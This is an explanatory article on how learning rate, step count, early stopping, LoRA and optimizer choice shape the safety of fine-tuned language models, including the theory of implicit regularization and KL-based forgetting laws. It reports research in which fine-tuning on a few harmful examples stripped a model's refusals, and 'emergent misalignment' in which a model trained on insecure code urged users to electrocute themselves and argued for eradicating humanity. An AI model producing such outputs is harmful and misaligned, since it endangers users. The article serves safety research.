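# How learning rate, number of steps and early stopping shape the safety of fine-tuned language models

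## Fine-tuning settings and how safety is measured

A large language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model to predict huge amounts of text. They then adjust the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples or against a reward. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. A hospital or software firm can also fine-tune a finished assistant for its own work, but this can remove the refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer nearly any harmful instruction by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

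Anyone who fine-tunes a model must choose beforehand how far each update moves the weights, how many updates to make, and when to stop. These settings, called hyperparameters, often appear in a paper's appendix, but they may partly determine what a safety experiment finds.

### Steps, batches and learning rates

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a target answer. The training program computes a loss for it: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer. Qi and colleagues write the whole job as a search for the change Δθ to the starting weights θ that makes the total loss smallest:

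minimize over Δθ: Σ −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

The formula contains no term for safety or for the size of Δθ, so if the model's weights stay close to their starting values, something else must keep them there.

The program approaches the minimum in small moves. It takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient g of their average loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and shifts the weights the other way:

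θ_new = θ_old − η × g

Each such update is called a step, and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.00001, a weight whose gradient is 2 moves by 0.00002.

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128, so an epoch took 43 steps, the last on a partly filled batch. With batches of 16, it would take 338 steps. The same number of epochs can therefore mean very different numbers of weight updates, depending on the batch size. Smaller batches also give noisier gradients, so practitioners often raise the learning rate along with the batch size. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the linear scaling rule.

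The learning rate for fine-tuning is usually ten to a hundred times lower than for pretraining. Lambert's example is OLMo 2, an open model whose developers used a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned its successor, Olmo 3, at 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁵, so "the usual small learning rate" can differ by a factor of five or more between generations of one model family.

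Those are peak rates, because most runs follow a schedule in which the rate climbs from near zero during a short warmup and then decays along a straight line or a cosine curve. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing safety defenses, warms up its cosine runs over the first 10 percent of steps and runs others at a constant rate with no warmup. A rate that decays steadily to zero averages half its peak, so if a constant-rate run has the same stated learning rate and number of steps, its learning rates summed over all steps are twice as large. The training budget consists of the steps and their learning rates.

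The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters too. Plain gradient descent applies the formula above as it stands. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and moves the weight by

η × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division cancels most of the gradient's scale. If every gradient shrinks a hundredfold, plain gradient descent takes steps a hundred times smaller, while Adam's hardly change. Under Adam the learning rate is thus roughly a cap on how far any one weight moves per step, and 43 steps at 10⁻⁵ can shift a weight by only about 0.0004. Plain gradient descent has no such cap. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks all trainable weights slightly at each step (weight decay).

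### LoRA and early stopping

Many experiments leave the original weights alone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, whose scaled product the model adds to it:

W + (α / r) × B × A

The rank r sets how thin the two LoRA matrices are. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and rank-32 LoRA adjusts about 262,000, or 1.6 percent. The factor α / r scales the update that LoRA adds to the original weights. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank 32 and α = 64, which multiplies the update by 2. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used the same values but divided α by the square root of the rank, which multiplies the update by about 11.3. A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is therefore not equivalent in the two setups.

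Early stopping means ending training, or choosing an earlier version of the model, before the training objective is fully optimized. The classic method tracks the loss on examples held out of training, called the validation loss, and ends training when it stops falling, because the model has then begun to memorize its training examples. The other method saves copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and selects one afterwards using any relevant test. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps and looked for the latest one that showed no significant loss of alignment. The two methods can select different versions of the model, because validation loss measures fit to the task and can keep falling while the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests.

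Customers who fine-tune closed models have fewer options. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2023, they could control only the number of epochs. Schreiber and Goldstein could lower the learning rate for GPT-4o, but the service returned only the final model.

A usable description of a run is therefore fairly long. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), for example, reports LoRA at rank 8 with α = 4, three epochs, batches of 5, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, cosine decay after 10 percent warmup, and weight decay of 0.1. Changing any of these settings produces a different model, though it may not be a less safe one.

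### Two kinds of training and two starting points

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring program gives each a number (the reward), and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences or a simple check that a sum is right. Steps, batches and learning rates work as before, but the training text changes as the model changes. Developers also commonly add an explicit penalty for drift by maximizing the average reward minus β times the distance from a reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

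The value of keeping a fine-tuned model close to its starting model depends on the starting model. A pretrained model only continues text and hasn't yet been trained to refuse anything. In Lambert's example, it responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Developers who align such a model want to keep its knowledge but change its behavior, and a run with too few steps or too low a learning rate won't change it enough.

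A customer starts from a model that its developer has already aligned, such as the Llama-2 chat model that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned. Small updates keep the model close to that starting point, which preserves its refusals along with its other behavior. The same small updates could leave a raw model only partly aligned, so anyone claiming that small updates are safe should specify the starting model.

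### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

Distance between weights is hard to interpret, since a tiny change to some weights can alter behavior more than a large change to others. Researchers therefore often compare output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The result is zero when the two are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

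Take one harmful request and two outcomes. The starting model refuses with probability 0.99 and answers with probability 0.01. After fine-tuning, each has probability 0.5. With the fine-tuned model as P, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

With the starting model as P, it is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

The KL divergence between the same two models is two and a half times as large in one direction as in the other. The larger value comes from the direction that developers normally penalize in reinforcement learning, often called reverse KL. It rises sharply when the fine-tuned model gives probability to outputs that the starting model almost never produced.

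Real answers have too many possible wordings to sum over, so researchers sample answers from P and average the difference in log-probabilities. They also average over a set of prompts, and the result depends heavily on which prompts they choose, because a model can be nearly unchanged on medical questions but very different on requests for weapons.

### Scoring refusals and emergent misalignment

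To test refusals, researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and report the share that it answers, called the harmful-response rate, attack success rate or harmfulness rate. The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search for stock phrases. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" to count refusals of harmless requests. This method misses refusals that politely change the subject, and it doesn't check whether an answer contains anything dangerous. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a detector of this kind labeled under 1 percent of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

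Most studies now use a judge, a second language model with a scoring guide. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses, and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted toward their harmfulness rate. *Unforgotten Safety* uses a different judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and averages over three other lists of requests. Because the judges and requests differ, the rates in the two papers are not directly comparable.

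Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task becomes broadly harmful or deceptive. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code and then asked it about other things. Domingues and colleagues recount that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. They count a change as emergent misalignment only if it does not simply reflect lost ability and appears outside the subject of the fine-tuning, which excludes bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice.

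The requests in this test are harmless. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found little signal on a standard set of harmful requests and concluded that the effect lies mainly in harmful answers to benign questions. Schreiber and Goldstein's figures for GPT-4o show that a refusal test alone would have missed this model's misalignment. After training on insecure code, 7.5 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, against 0.2 percent after training on secure code. It refused 98.1 percent of harmful requests after training on insecure code and 99.0 percent after training on secure code.

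The usual procedure asks a model eight open-ended questions repeatedly; Rao and colleagues took 50 answers to each. A judge rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) also excludes refusals and stray computer code from the count. The coherence threshold is needed because a judge may give gibberish a low alignment score. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the misalignment rate would rise whenever fluency fell if there were no threshold. This matters when comparing learning rates, because a rate set too high can wreck a model's fluency.

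Studies also compare the fine-tuned model with different baselines. Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the result for a model trained on secure code, while Domingues and colleagues measure the change from the starting model as a share of how much worse that model could get. Domingues and colleagues also score eight behaviors separately, which can reveal changes that a single test misses. Averaged over eight models, insecure-code training scored 0.00 on the eight-question test, but discriminatory answers rose by 18 percent of the maximum possible increase.

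A judge model is given only text and often has no way to check it, so bad advice in a confident professional tone can pass. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that judges also do worse on models whose style differs from that of the models they were validated on. This matters here because fine-tuning changes style. Results also depend on the cutoff, since a one-point difference in score can change the verdict. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers with different judges and cutoff rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

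Comparisons within one study are more robust. When *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the alignment cutoff between 20 and 40, the direction of the effect stayed the same in over 96 percent of 75 runs, though its size changed.

### When a finding depends on a setting silently

The choice of which settings to tune can also change the result of a comparison between optimizers. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison on an image classifier. When they tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, plain gradient descent performed better than Adam. When they also tuned ε, the tiny constant in Adam's formula, that advantage disappeared. Both results were statistically sound, but a reader who saw only one of them would have learned something false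 about optimizers in general.

A safety finding silently depends on a setting when changing the setting would change the finding and the claim doesn't mention it. For example, "This defense preserves refusals during fine-tuning" hides such a dependence if the defense works only at certain learning rates. *AsFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that with two earlier defenses, harmful responses rose rapidly once the learning rate left a narrow range. A result that holds only at small learning rates can still be useful to people who train at them. The dependence becomes a problem when nobody knows where the range ends, and Gupta and colleagues find that studies of misalignment routinely report a single configuration. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, object more broadly to treating a model as fixed when it is a snapshot of a training process.

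Views differ on how much of a fine-tuned model's good behavior comes from the learning rate and length of training, and on whether published safety findings would hold under different settings. One view is that small steps and short runs keep the model near its starting point, much as an explicit penalty on change would. Another is that only the change in the model's outputs matters, whatever settings produced it. A third is that the data and the direction in which it pushes the model matter most, so a short run on the wrong examples can do more damage than a long run on the right ones.

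## The view that small steps and short runs act as a penalty on change

On one view, a small learning rate and a short run act like a penalty on moving away from the starting model, even though the fine-tuning loss contains no such penalty. Researchers call this implicit regularization, meaning a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure rather than the objective. For simple models, mathematicians can write down the implicit penalty exactly.

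### How far the weights can travel

Under plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. The straight-line distance from start to finish can't exceed the length of the path, so

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ Σ η_t × ‖g_t‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient's length never exceeds 2, then 100 steps move the weights by at most 2.

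A second bound is often tighter. On a smooth loss, a small enough step lowers the loss by at least half of η‖g‖². Adding this up over the run and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ √(2 × S × D)

where S is the sum of the learning rates and D is the total fall in the loss. If those 100 steps lower the loss by 0.5, then S is 1 and the weights have moved by at most 1. Neither bound requires a simple model. Both hold for a neural network, though the second assumes that every step uses the whole dataset.

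Under Adam, the learning rate roughly caps how far each weight moves per step. A weight moves by nearly the full amount when its gradient is steady, and by less when the gradient keeps changing sign. It can exceed the cap for a few steps if a large gradient follows a run of small ones.

If every weight in a 7-billion-weight model moves by 0.00043, the most that 43 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ allow, the total distance is 0.00043 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 36. If a typical weight has size 0.02, that is only about 2 percent of the length of the whole weight vector.

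Since even a small movement can change behavior a great deal, the argument for safety also depends on which directions the weights move in.

### Early stopping as a penalty in least squares

The clearest case is least squares, where the model's output is linear in its weights and the loss is the squared error. The loss is then shaped like a bowl, and its curvature s along each axis measures how much the training data vary in that direction.

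Put the origin at the starting weights. Let x be the distance moved along one axis and x* the position of the best fit, so that the loss along that axis is ½s(x − x*)². Now shrink the learning rate towards zero while raising the number of steps, so that their product t stays fixed. This limit is called gradient flow, and t acts as time:

dx/dt = −s(x − x*), which gives x(t) = (1 − exp(−st)) × x*

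Suppose a run instead trains to completion with an explicit penalty of ½λx² added to the loss, where x is the distance moved. The sum of loss and penalty has zero slope at x = s/(s + λ) × x*. If λ = 1/t, the run covers a fraction st/(1 + st) of the distance to x*.

| st | Covered by time t, no penalty | Covered at completion, penalty 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |

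The two methods nearly agree in directions where the data give little support, and both barely move the weights there. This is because the gradient along a direction is proportional to its curvature, s. At the same distance from the fit, the weights start moving a hundredth as fast along a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, and they never move along a direction with no curvature, however long the run.

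Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on billing questions. If some combination of weights affects only requests about weapons, the billing data produce almost no gradient along it, so a short run barely moves it from the value the developer set. Even training to convergence keeps some of this protection. In least squares, for example, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to the starting weights.

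The penalty pulls the weights towards the starting model, whereas AdamW's weight decay pulls them towards zero. A run can therefore use weight decay and still have no explicit term that preserves the starting model's behavior.

Early stopping matches a penalty of a single strength only approximately, but it exactly matches one whose strength varies with curvature. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) showed that gradient flow at time t solves a penalized least-squares problem in which the penalty's strength in a direction of curvature s is s/(exp(st) − 1). At t = 1, that strength is 0.95 for s = 0.1, 0.58 for s = 1, and about 0.0005 for s = 10. The penalty is close to 1/t where curvature is low and almost zero where it is high.

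Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, recovered this penalty from trained models. They ran gradient descent on synthetic data with 1,000 examples and 10 features, stopped at step 500, and looked for the penalty whose gradient would cancel the remaining gradient of the loss. By combining ten such runs on different datasets, they recovered the matrix that the theory predicts. They also fitted a simplified penalty to a single run, and training to completion with that penalty gave the same weights as stopping early.

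### How good the match is

Ali and colleagues compared early stopping with an explicit penalty by their risk, the expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. They proved that the risk of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression (least squares with a squared penalty) at penalty strength 1/t. The bound holds at every stopping time and for any set of features.

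The factor of 1.69 comes from splitting the error in each direction into two parts. The first remains because the weights haven't reached their target, and it is never larger under early stopping than under the penalty. The second comes from fitting noise and grows with the square of how far the weights move. Early stopping moves them at most 1.2985 times as far as the penalty does, so this second part is at most 1.69 times as large.

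The gap is typically smaller. When early stopping and the penalty are both tuned as well as possible and the true coefficients favor no direction, the ratio of their average risks lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the risk at the best stopping time was within 0.4 percent of the risk at the best penalty.

Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, brings the two even closer. *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) gives a bound of 1.54 with a penalty of 2/t², and 1.035 when both methods are optimally tuned. The proof assumes strong damping, so that the weights approach the fit without oscillating.

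But early stopping, even at the best time, generally falls short of the best explicit penalty, as *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) proves. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as data with the same curvature in every direction they span.

The table above suggests why. With a penalty of strength 1, training covers 50 percent of the way in the direction where s = 1 and 91 percent where s = 10. Stopping at t = 0.69 without the penalty also covers 50 percent in the weaker direction, but 99.9 percent in the stronger one. No single stopping time matches the penalty in both directions. Stark and Steinberger found that with the best penalty, further training at a suitable step size only reduces the error, so there is no reason to stop early.

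Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*. On every problem in a broad class, gradient descent stopped at the right time has a risk at most a constant factor times that of ridge regression, while on some problems ridge regression is far worse even when optimally tuned.

The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the true coefficients. Stark and Steinberger average over coefficients with no preferred direction, which suits a penalty that treats all directions alike. Wu and colleagues also allow the true coefficients to lie mainly in directions that the data strongly support. In those directions, the penalty continues to shrink the weights, whereas the shrinkage from early stopping soon fades.

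### Other losses and other kinds of distance

Language models are trained to minimize the negative logarithm of a probability, which is closer to logistic regression than to least squares. This matters for long runs because a logistic model that can classify every training example correctly can always lower its loss further by making its weights larger. Its weights would therefore grow without limit if training never stopped.

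*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the change made by an early-stopped run with the change made under a squared penalty of strength 1/t. For any convex, smooth loss, including logistic regression, the two changes differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths lies between 0.585 and 3.415. This is a much looser match than in least squares. The paper also constructs a dataset of two examples on which the distance between the two solutions grows without bound as training continues.

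Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, put such results into one framework. For a convex, smooth loss f and any comparison weights z, they showed that

f(θ_T) − f(z) ≤ (‖θ_0 − z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖²) / (2 × Σ η_t)

If some weights z fit the data well and lie near the starting weights, the run soon fits the data almost as well as z does. The run needs a larger training budget to do this if the only weights that fit well are far away.

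Their framework also covers mirror descent, a family of methods that replaces squared distance with another measure of how far the weights have moved. One member, exponentiated gradient descent, works on weights that are themselves probabilities. Each step multiplies every probability by exp(−η × gradient) and rescales them to sum to 1. If option i has a fixed cost c_i, then after T steps

θ_i ∝ θ_0,i × exp(−ηT × c_i)

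Minimizing the average cost plus λ times the KL divergence from the starting probabilities gives θ_i ∝ θ_0,i × exp(−c_i/λ). This matches the result of training for T steps at learning rate η when λ = 1/(ηT), so here early stopping has exactly the same effect as a KL penalty.

This looks like the KL penalty that developers use in reinforcement learning. But there the probabilities are the model's outputs, and developers change them indirectly by training billions of weights with Adam, so the exact result doesn't carry over.

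The choice of optimizer therefore determines what kind of change the hidden penalty discourages. *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (2025) gives another example, coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time and behaves like a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty favors changing a few weights and leaving the rest alone.

### Does the penalty protect what the model already knew?

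Most of these theorems concern accuracy on the new task, but refusals are part of the behavior a model had before fine-tuning. The closest theory on whether the model keeps them comes from continual learning, where a model trains on a sequence of tasks without access to earlier data.

Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, studied a linear model that takes N steps on each of T tasks, starting each task from the weights left by the previous one. They measured the error averaged over all tasks so far. When the tasks' true coefficients come from one common distribution, the best learning rate shrinks in proportion to ln T/(NT). At that learning rate and for large T, training for a fixed number of steps performs as well as an optimally tuned penalty on distance from the previous weights.

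With this rule, someone who finds the best learning rate for 10 tasks can multiply it by about 0.03 to get the best rate for 1,000. An earlier analysis, *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025), likewise derived the same error bound for a limited step budget as for an explicit penalty.

The common distribution matters because it means one set of weights can serve all the tasks reasonably well. Fine-tuning a chat model to answer requests it used to refuse breaks that assumption, because no one set of weights can satisfy both the old training and the new.

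An equal penalty in all directions also doesn't account for which directions the old behavior depends on. In *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) constructed an example with two tasks and two weights, where each task mainly provides information about a different weight. In this example, even the best equal penalty can do arbitrarily worse than one tailored to each weight. They proved that early stopping can reproduce the tailored penalty, but only if the learning rate can differ by direction. An ordinary fine-tuning run lacks the information about earlier training needed to set those rates.

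The hidden penalty therefore protects directions that the new data barely affect. If the billing data strongly affect weights that also support refusals, a short run can still move those weights most of the way to the values they would reach in a long run.

### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

A neural network isn't linear in its weights, but it can behave almost as if it were. For a small change Δ to the starting weights,

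f(x; θ_0 + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · Δ

where f is the model's output and ∇f lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. If the approximation holds throughout the run, fine-tuning amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are those sensitivities, and under a squared loss the least-squares results apply directly.

Researchers call this the lazy regime. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) characterizes it by a vanishingly small change in the network's hidden representations, the internal patterns it computes from an input. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, those representations change, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes them as becoming task-specific and low-dimensional.

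When small networks were trained to judge whether two symbols were the same, the lazier ones needed more training data because they couldn't reshape their representations to suit the comparison. This limitation could help preserve a model that is already aligned, but make it harder to align one that isn't aligned yet.

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) empirically validates lazy behavior in fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning isn't always lazy, and that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep it lazy.

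The linear theory explains why a short run stays close to the starting point, but it describes a real model only if the model stays close enough for the linear approximation to hold. This needs to be checked for each run, and the approximation is less likely to hold with a higher learning rate or a longer run.

### What gradient flow leaves out

A more basic problem with crediting the learning rate in particular is that, in gradient flow, it matters only through its product with the number of steps. Halving the rate and doubling the steps gives the same weights. (With momentum, what matters is the number of steps times the square root of the learning rate.) Two runs without momentum that differ only in learning rate follow the same path at different speeds, so they are the same model when they reach the same training loss.

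If the learning rate changes a model's behavior at the same training loss, the cause must be something that gradient flow omits: the finite size of the steps, the noise from small batches, or an adaptive optimizer such as Adam.

Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, worked out the effect of finite steps exactly, for any starting weights and any learning-rate schedule. After k steps, the fraction of the gap that remains in a direction of curvature s is

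(1 − η_1 s) × (1 − η_2 s) × … × (1 − η_k s)

With s = 1 and the product of rate and steps fixed at 1, two steps at a rate of 0.5 cover 75 percent of the gap, ten steps at 0.1 cover 65 percent, and gradient flow covers 63 percent. The stopped solution still solves a penalized problem, but the strength of the penalty now depends on the schedule as well as the direction.

A small example shows how this can matter at matched loss. One direction has curvature 1, another has curvature 0.1, and training starts at distance 1 from the best fit in each.

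| Run | Movement in the weak direction | Gradient flow at the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step at rate 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 steps at rate 1.8 | 63% | 14% |

At a rate of 1, a single step reaches the exact fit in the strong direction, and the loss falls before the weak direction has moved much. At 1.8, every step overshoots in the strong direction, so the loss stays high while the weak direction moves far. Above 2, the run diverges. Large steps can therefore move the weakly supported directions either less or more than small steps do, and least-squares theory gives no general reason to expect the lower rate to be safer.

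The finite-step effect has an approximate version for neural networks. Rudoler and colleagues describe an earlier result by Barrett and Dherin that gradient descent with step size η closely follows gradient flow on a modified loss, which adds η/4 times the squared length of the gradient. A higher learning rate thus penalizes steep regions more strongly. Rudoler and colleagues estimated the coefficient from training trajectories and compared it with the predicted value. The penalty depends on the steepness of the loss and does not include distance from the starting model.

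The noise in stochastic gradient descent can also help or hurt, depending on the problem. In their study of linear regression risks, Wu and colleagues compared gradient descent on the full dataset with stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. They found that each method can be far worse than the other on some problems.

Adam is the most serious problem for the argument because it weakens the mechanism that protects poorly supported directions. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.01. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, plain gradient descent has moved the first by 0.001 and the second by 0.00001, while Adam has moved both by about 0.001. Under Adam, the second weight keeps some protection only if its gradient changes sign often enough that the gradient's running average stays small compared with its typical size.

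Adam's averages also cover a fixed number of recent steps. If a developer halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps, the averages cover half as much movement in the weights, so the new run may follow a different path from the original. Experiments on learning rate and forgetting, including those with schedules that adapt the rate to the loss, can test how much any of this matters in language models.

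## The view that change in outputs matters, whatever the settings

A second view is that the learning rate and the number of steps matter only through how far they move the model's outputs. If so, one measurement on the finished model is enough, and nobody needs to work out what Adam, batch noise or large steps do to the weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose as a law that the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets, whatever the algorithm or hyperparameters.

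The law would be very practical if it held. A language model has too many old abilities to test one by one, but whoever fine-tunes it always has the prompts for the new task.

### The experiments behind the law

Shenfeld and colleagues began by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on math problems, chemistry questions and software tool use in separate runs. They also trained a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. In math and chemistry, the supervised runs imitated correct answers written by stronger models.

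The researchers trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because one run of each method would have compared only two arbitrary settings. The supervised language-model runs used learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 16 to 128, one or two epochs and two schedules. The reinforcement learning runs used learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks, which cover common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

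Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning consistently weakened old abilities, most of all in math, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp drop on the old ones.

To find out why, they needed hundreds of runs trained to convergence, which would have taken too much compute with a language model, so they built a toy task. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. Many different policies (sets of answer probabilities) are therefore fully correct. They pretrained the network on this task and on recognizing items of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. They used 15 learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, two schedules,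 one or two epochs and checkpoints along the way, which gave about 500 results for each method.

Forgetting under both methods fell on one curve when plotted against KL. A quadratic fit explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Two sets of arbitrary training labels gave different trade-offs but the same curve. The fit was looser for the language models (R² = 0.71), which the paper attributes to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

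They also changed the KL deliberately. For each image, they calculated the correct label distribution closest to the starting model's answers and drew supervised labels from it. Training on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, if its labels are close to the starting model's answers. But the experiment changed the labels as well as the KL, so it doesn't fully isolate KL as the cause.

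Other measures of change did worse in the toy task:

| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL, starting model as P | 0.96 |
| KL, fine-tuned model as P | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by sensitivity on the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

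A small training budget limits how far the weights move, so the low figures for weight change are a problem for the view that small steps protect a model. Some runs moved the weights a long way without causing forgetting, and others caused forgetting after moving them only a little.

### Why sampling from the model favors nearby solutions

A supervised dataset may contain answers that the model was very unlikely to produce. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so it mostly strengthens correct answers that were already fairly common.

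Suppose the starting model gives probability 0.6 to a wrong answer, 0.3 to right answer A and 0.1 to right answer B. If training discards the wrong samples and fits the model to the rest, the result is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. With the fine-tuned model as P, the divergence is

0.75 × ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1) ≈ 0.92 nats.

No fully correct policy is closer. Training on a supervised dataset that contains only answer B leads to a policy at ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats, which also answers correctly every time.

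The forgetting law uses the other direction, with the starting model as P. The divergence is then infinite for both policies, because they give zero probability to an answer that the starting model often gave. Real models don't reach exactly zero. If the first policy keeps 0.01 on the wrong answer and splits the rest three to one, its divergence is 2.09 nats. A policy with 0.01 on the wrong answer, 0.01 on A and 0.98 on B has a divergence of 3.25 nats. The order is the same, but both sums include a term of 2.46 nats for giving up the wrong answer, which the training was meant to achieve. A high KL in this direction can therefore reflect successful learning as well as needless drift.

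Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, converges to the closest fully correct policy, with the fine-tuned model as P. Their proof treats each round as two operations: keep only the correct answers, then refit the model to them. It assumes:

- a single choice from a finite set of answers, with a reward of 0 or 1;
- a set of available policies that forms an exponential family, gives every answer some probability and includes a fully correct policy;
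- refitting that is exact, or whose errors add up to a finite total.

If any answer is wrong, the second assumption can hold only in the limit, because a fully correct policy gives wrong answers zero probability. The policies that a neural network can represent also don't generally form an exponential family, as the paper acknowledges.

Small gradient steps also give a different result from exact refitting. If each of the three answers has its own adjustable score and training follows the average policy gradient in tiny steps, A's score rises faster than B's because the model samples A more often. By the time 99 percent of the answers are right, A has a probability of about 0.95 and B about 0.04. This policy is about 1.0 nats from the starting model, compared with 0.86 for the closest policy with the same accuracy. Reinforcement learning still ends up far closer to the starting model than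 training on B would.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it penalizes wrong answers. To see whether the penalty mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry task, one for each combination of sampling from the current model or not and penalizing wrong answers or not. The two methods that sampled from the current model (on-policy methods) stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less, with or without the penalty.

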